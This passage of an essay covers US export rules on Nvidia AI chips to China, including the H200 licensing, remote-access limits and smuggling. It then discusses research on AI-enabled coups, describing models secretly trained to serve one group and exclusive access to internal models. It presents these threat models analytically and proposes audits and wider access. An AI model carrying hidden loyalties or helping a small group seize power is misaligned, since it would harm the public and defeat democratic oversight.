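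Lutnick's second remark shows a motive familiar from the F-35. A Chinese company whose engineers write software for Nvidia's chips will find it harder to change supplier. Chinese regulators noticed this risk too, and at the end of that July they summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 could be tracked or shut down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches, much as the Pentagon had said of the F-35 a few months earlier.

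Lutnick's description soon went out of date. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a Commerce Department rule, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of the H200 from 15 January 2026. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has more than six times the H20's TPP and is only one generation behind Blackwell. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, said in a bureau statement that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

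The conditions resemble those on arms sales meant to preserve a regional balance. A company may send China at most half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to American customers, and its exports must not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment to check that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter stated.

This time the main obstacle was the buyer's government, as Beijing restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. The first chips arrived only in August, under Chinese import licences, and most of each company's American-approved allowance had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

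Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but said on 17 November that it was no longer shipping them. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which cites earlier Reuters reporting. The UAE turned down the F-35 because of the American conditions, whereas Beijing seems to object more to relying on the seller at all.

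### The rules in December 2026

Washington normally refuses sales of Blackwell chips to China. In November President Trump said he would allow them in two or three years, because Nvidia would "have something else" by then, according to *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026). The same policy of delay explains much of the gap between exported Soviet tanks and the newest ones. In late November he then told reporters that China should not have Blackwell, according to Kommersant's *Трамп* (2026). This does not necessarily contradict his earlier statement, which was about later years.

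Congress may temporarily take the decision away from him. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported adding restrictions on chip sales to the annual defence bill, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). One of the measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of 5 December it was not yet law.

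None of this stops smuggling, and the Hindi newspaper Jagran reported in November 2026 that traders in Shenzhen were openly selling banned Nvidia chips, including the B300, a Blackwell model. Another bill before Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to track their exported chips, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Buyers who already suspect a kill switch are unlikely to welcome tracking.

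A Chinese company can also rent chips in another country's data centre. Under a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200s. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 had a combined TPP of 32.4 million, well above the limit. Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

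The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as aligning controls on remote access with those on physical shipments. This would make little sense if the US government mainly wanted to hide the chips' design, because a customer who rents a chip in Malaysia cannot open it, but can train the same model on it as the owner could. Downgrading would not hide the design either, because the downgraded H20 and the H100 are both Hopper chips, and a laboratory that dissects one can learn a lot about the other.

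Keeping a hosted AI model's weights on a server likewise protects them from study. It doesn't by itself limit what customers can do with the model's answers, so Fable also needs its classifiers.

### Who controls the best models

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that keeping the best models internal is itself a danger. Anyone who wants to seize a country has so far needed help from many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could do these people's work, a small group could seize power with far fewer supporters.

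They think exclusive access is one way this could happen. The head of an AI company, or a few officials, could use models that nobody else has to plan strategy, break into computers or design weapons, while anyone who might resist has only weaker models. The other ways involve the AI systems' loyalty. A leader could openly have systems built to obey him, or someone could secretly train widely used systems to serve them.

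In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues explain how the gap might grow without outsiders noticing. A company uses its best model to speed up its AI research, which produces a better model, which speeds up the research further. If it releases none of these models, voters and regulators continue to judge its power by its public products. Stix and colleagues point out that other dangerous industries, such as laboratories that handle pathogens, have to follow rules even for things they never sell.

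Arms exporters have long kept their best weapons for themselves, and few people see a coup risk in America's refusal to export the F-22. But Congress funds the US Air Force, an elected president commands it, and its officers are supposed to refuse illegal orders. The executives of a company that holds back its best AI model answer mainly to its board and investors. The company has no soldiers, though, and it is uncertain whether even a very capable model could make up for that.

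The main reply is that releasing a dangerous model gives its abilities to attackers too. If 100 million people have access and one in ten million wants to use the model to cause mass deaths (invented figures), there are ten would-be attackers. Withholding the model's most dangerous abilities stops all ten from using it for this. For abilities in biology, where defences such as vaccines take months to produce, this reply seems stronger than the worry about coups.

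The risk of theft also justifies caution, but mainly about releasing weights. A company can let a thousand more organisations use a model without giving any of them a copy. Wider access makes distillation easier, but the copier still starts late and usually ends up with a weaker model.

The danger of exclusive access depends partly on the size of the lead. Model 2 appears to be about a month ahead of Mythos 5, which is too little to give anyone much power over a state. But a month's lead could come to matter more. If AI tripled the speed of AI research, a three-month lead would represent as much progress as nine months did before. The unreleased models that Axios's anonymous sources described in November may be the beginning of this.

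Davidson and colleagues propose giving several independent groups access to the most capable systems, so that no single group has a monopoly, and having outsiders check the models for secret loyalties. This would not require companies to release everything. Anthropic partly did this by giving outside organisations early access to Mythos Preview, but it chose them itself, largely to find and repair security flaws, and they had no authority over the company. Companies could give courts, legislators and auditors the same kind of hosted access without handing over the weights, and with less risk of misuse than a public release. These bodies would also need access to internal models like Model 2.
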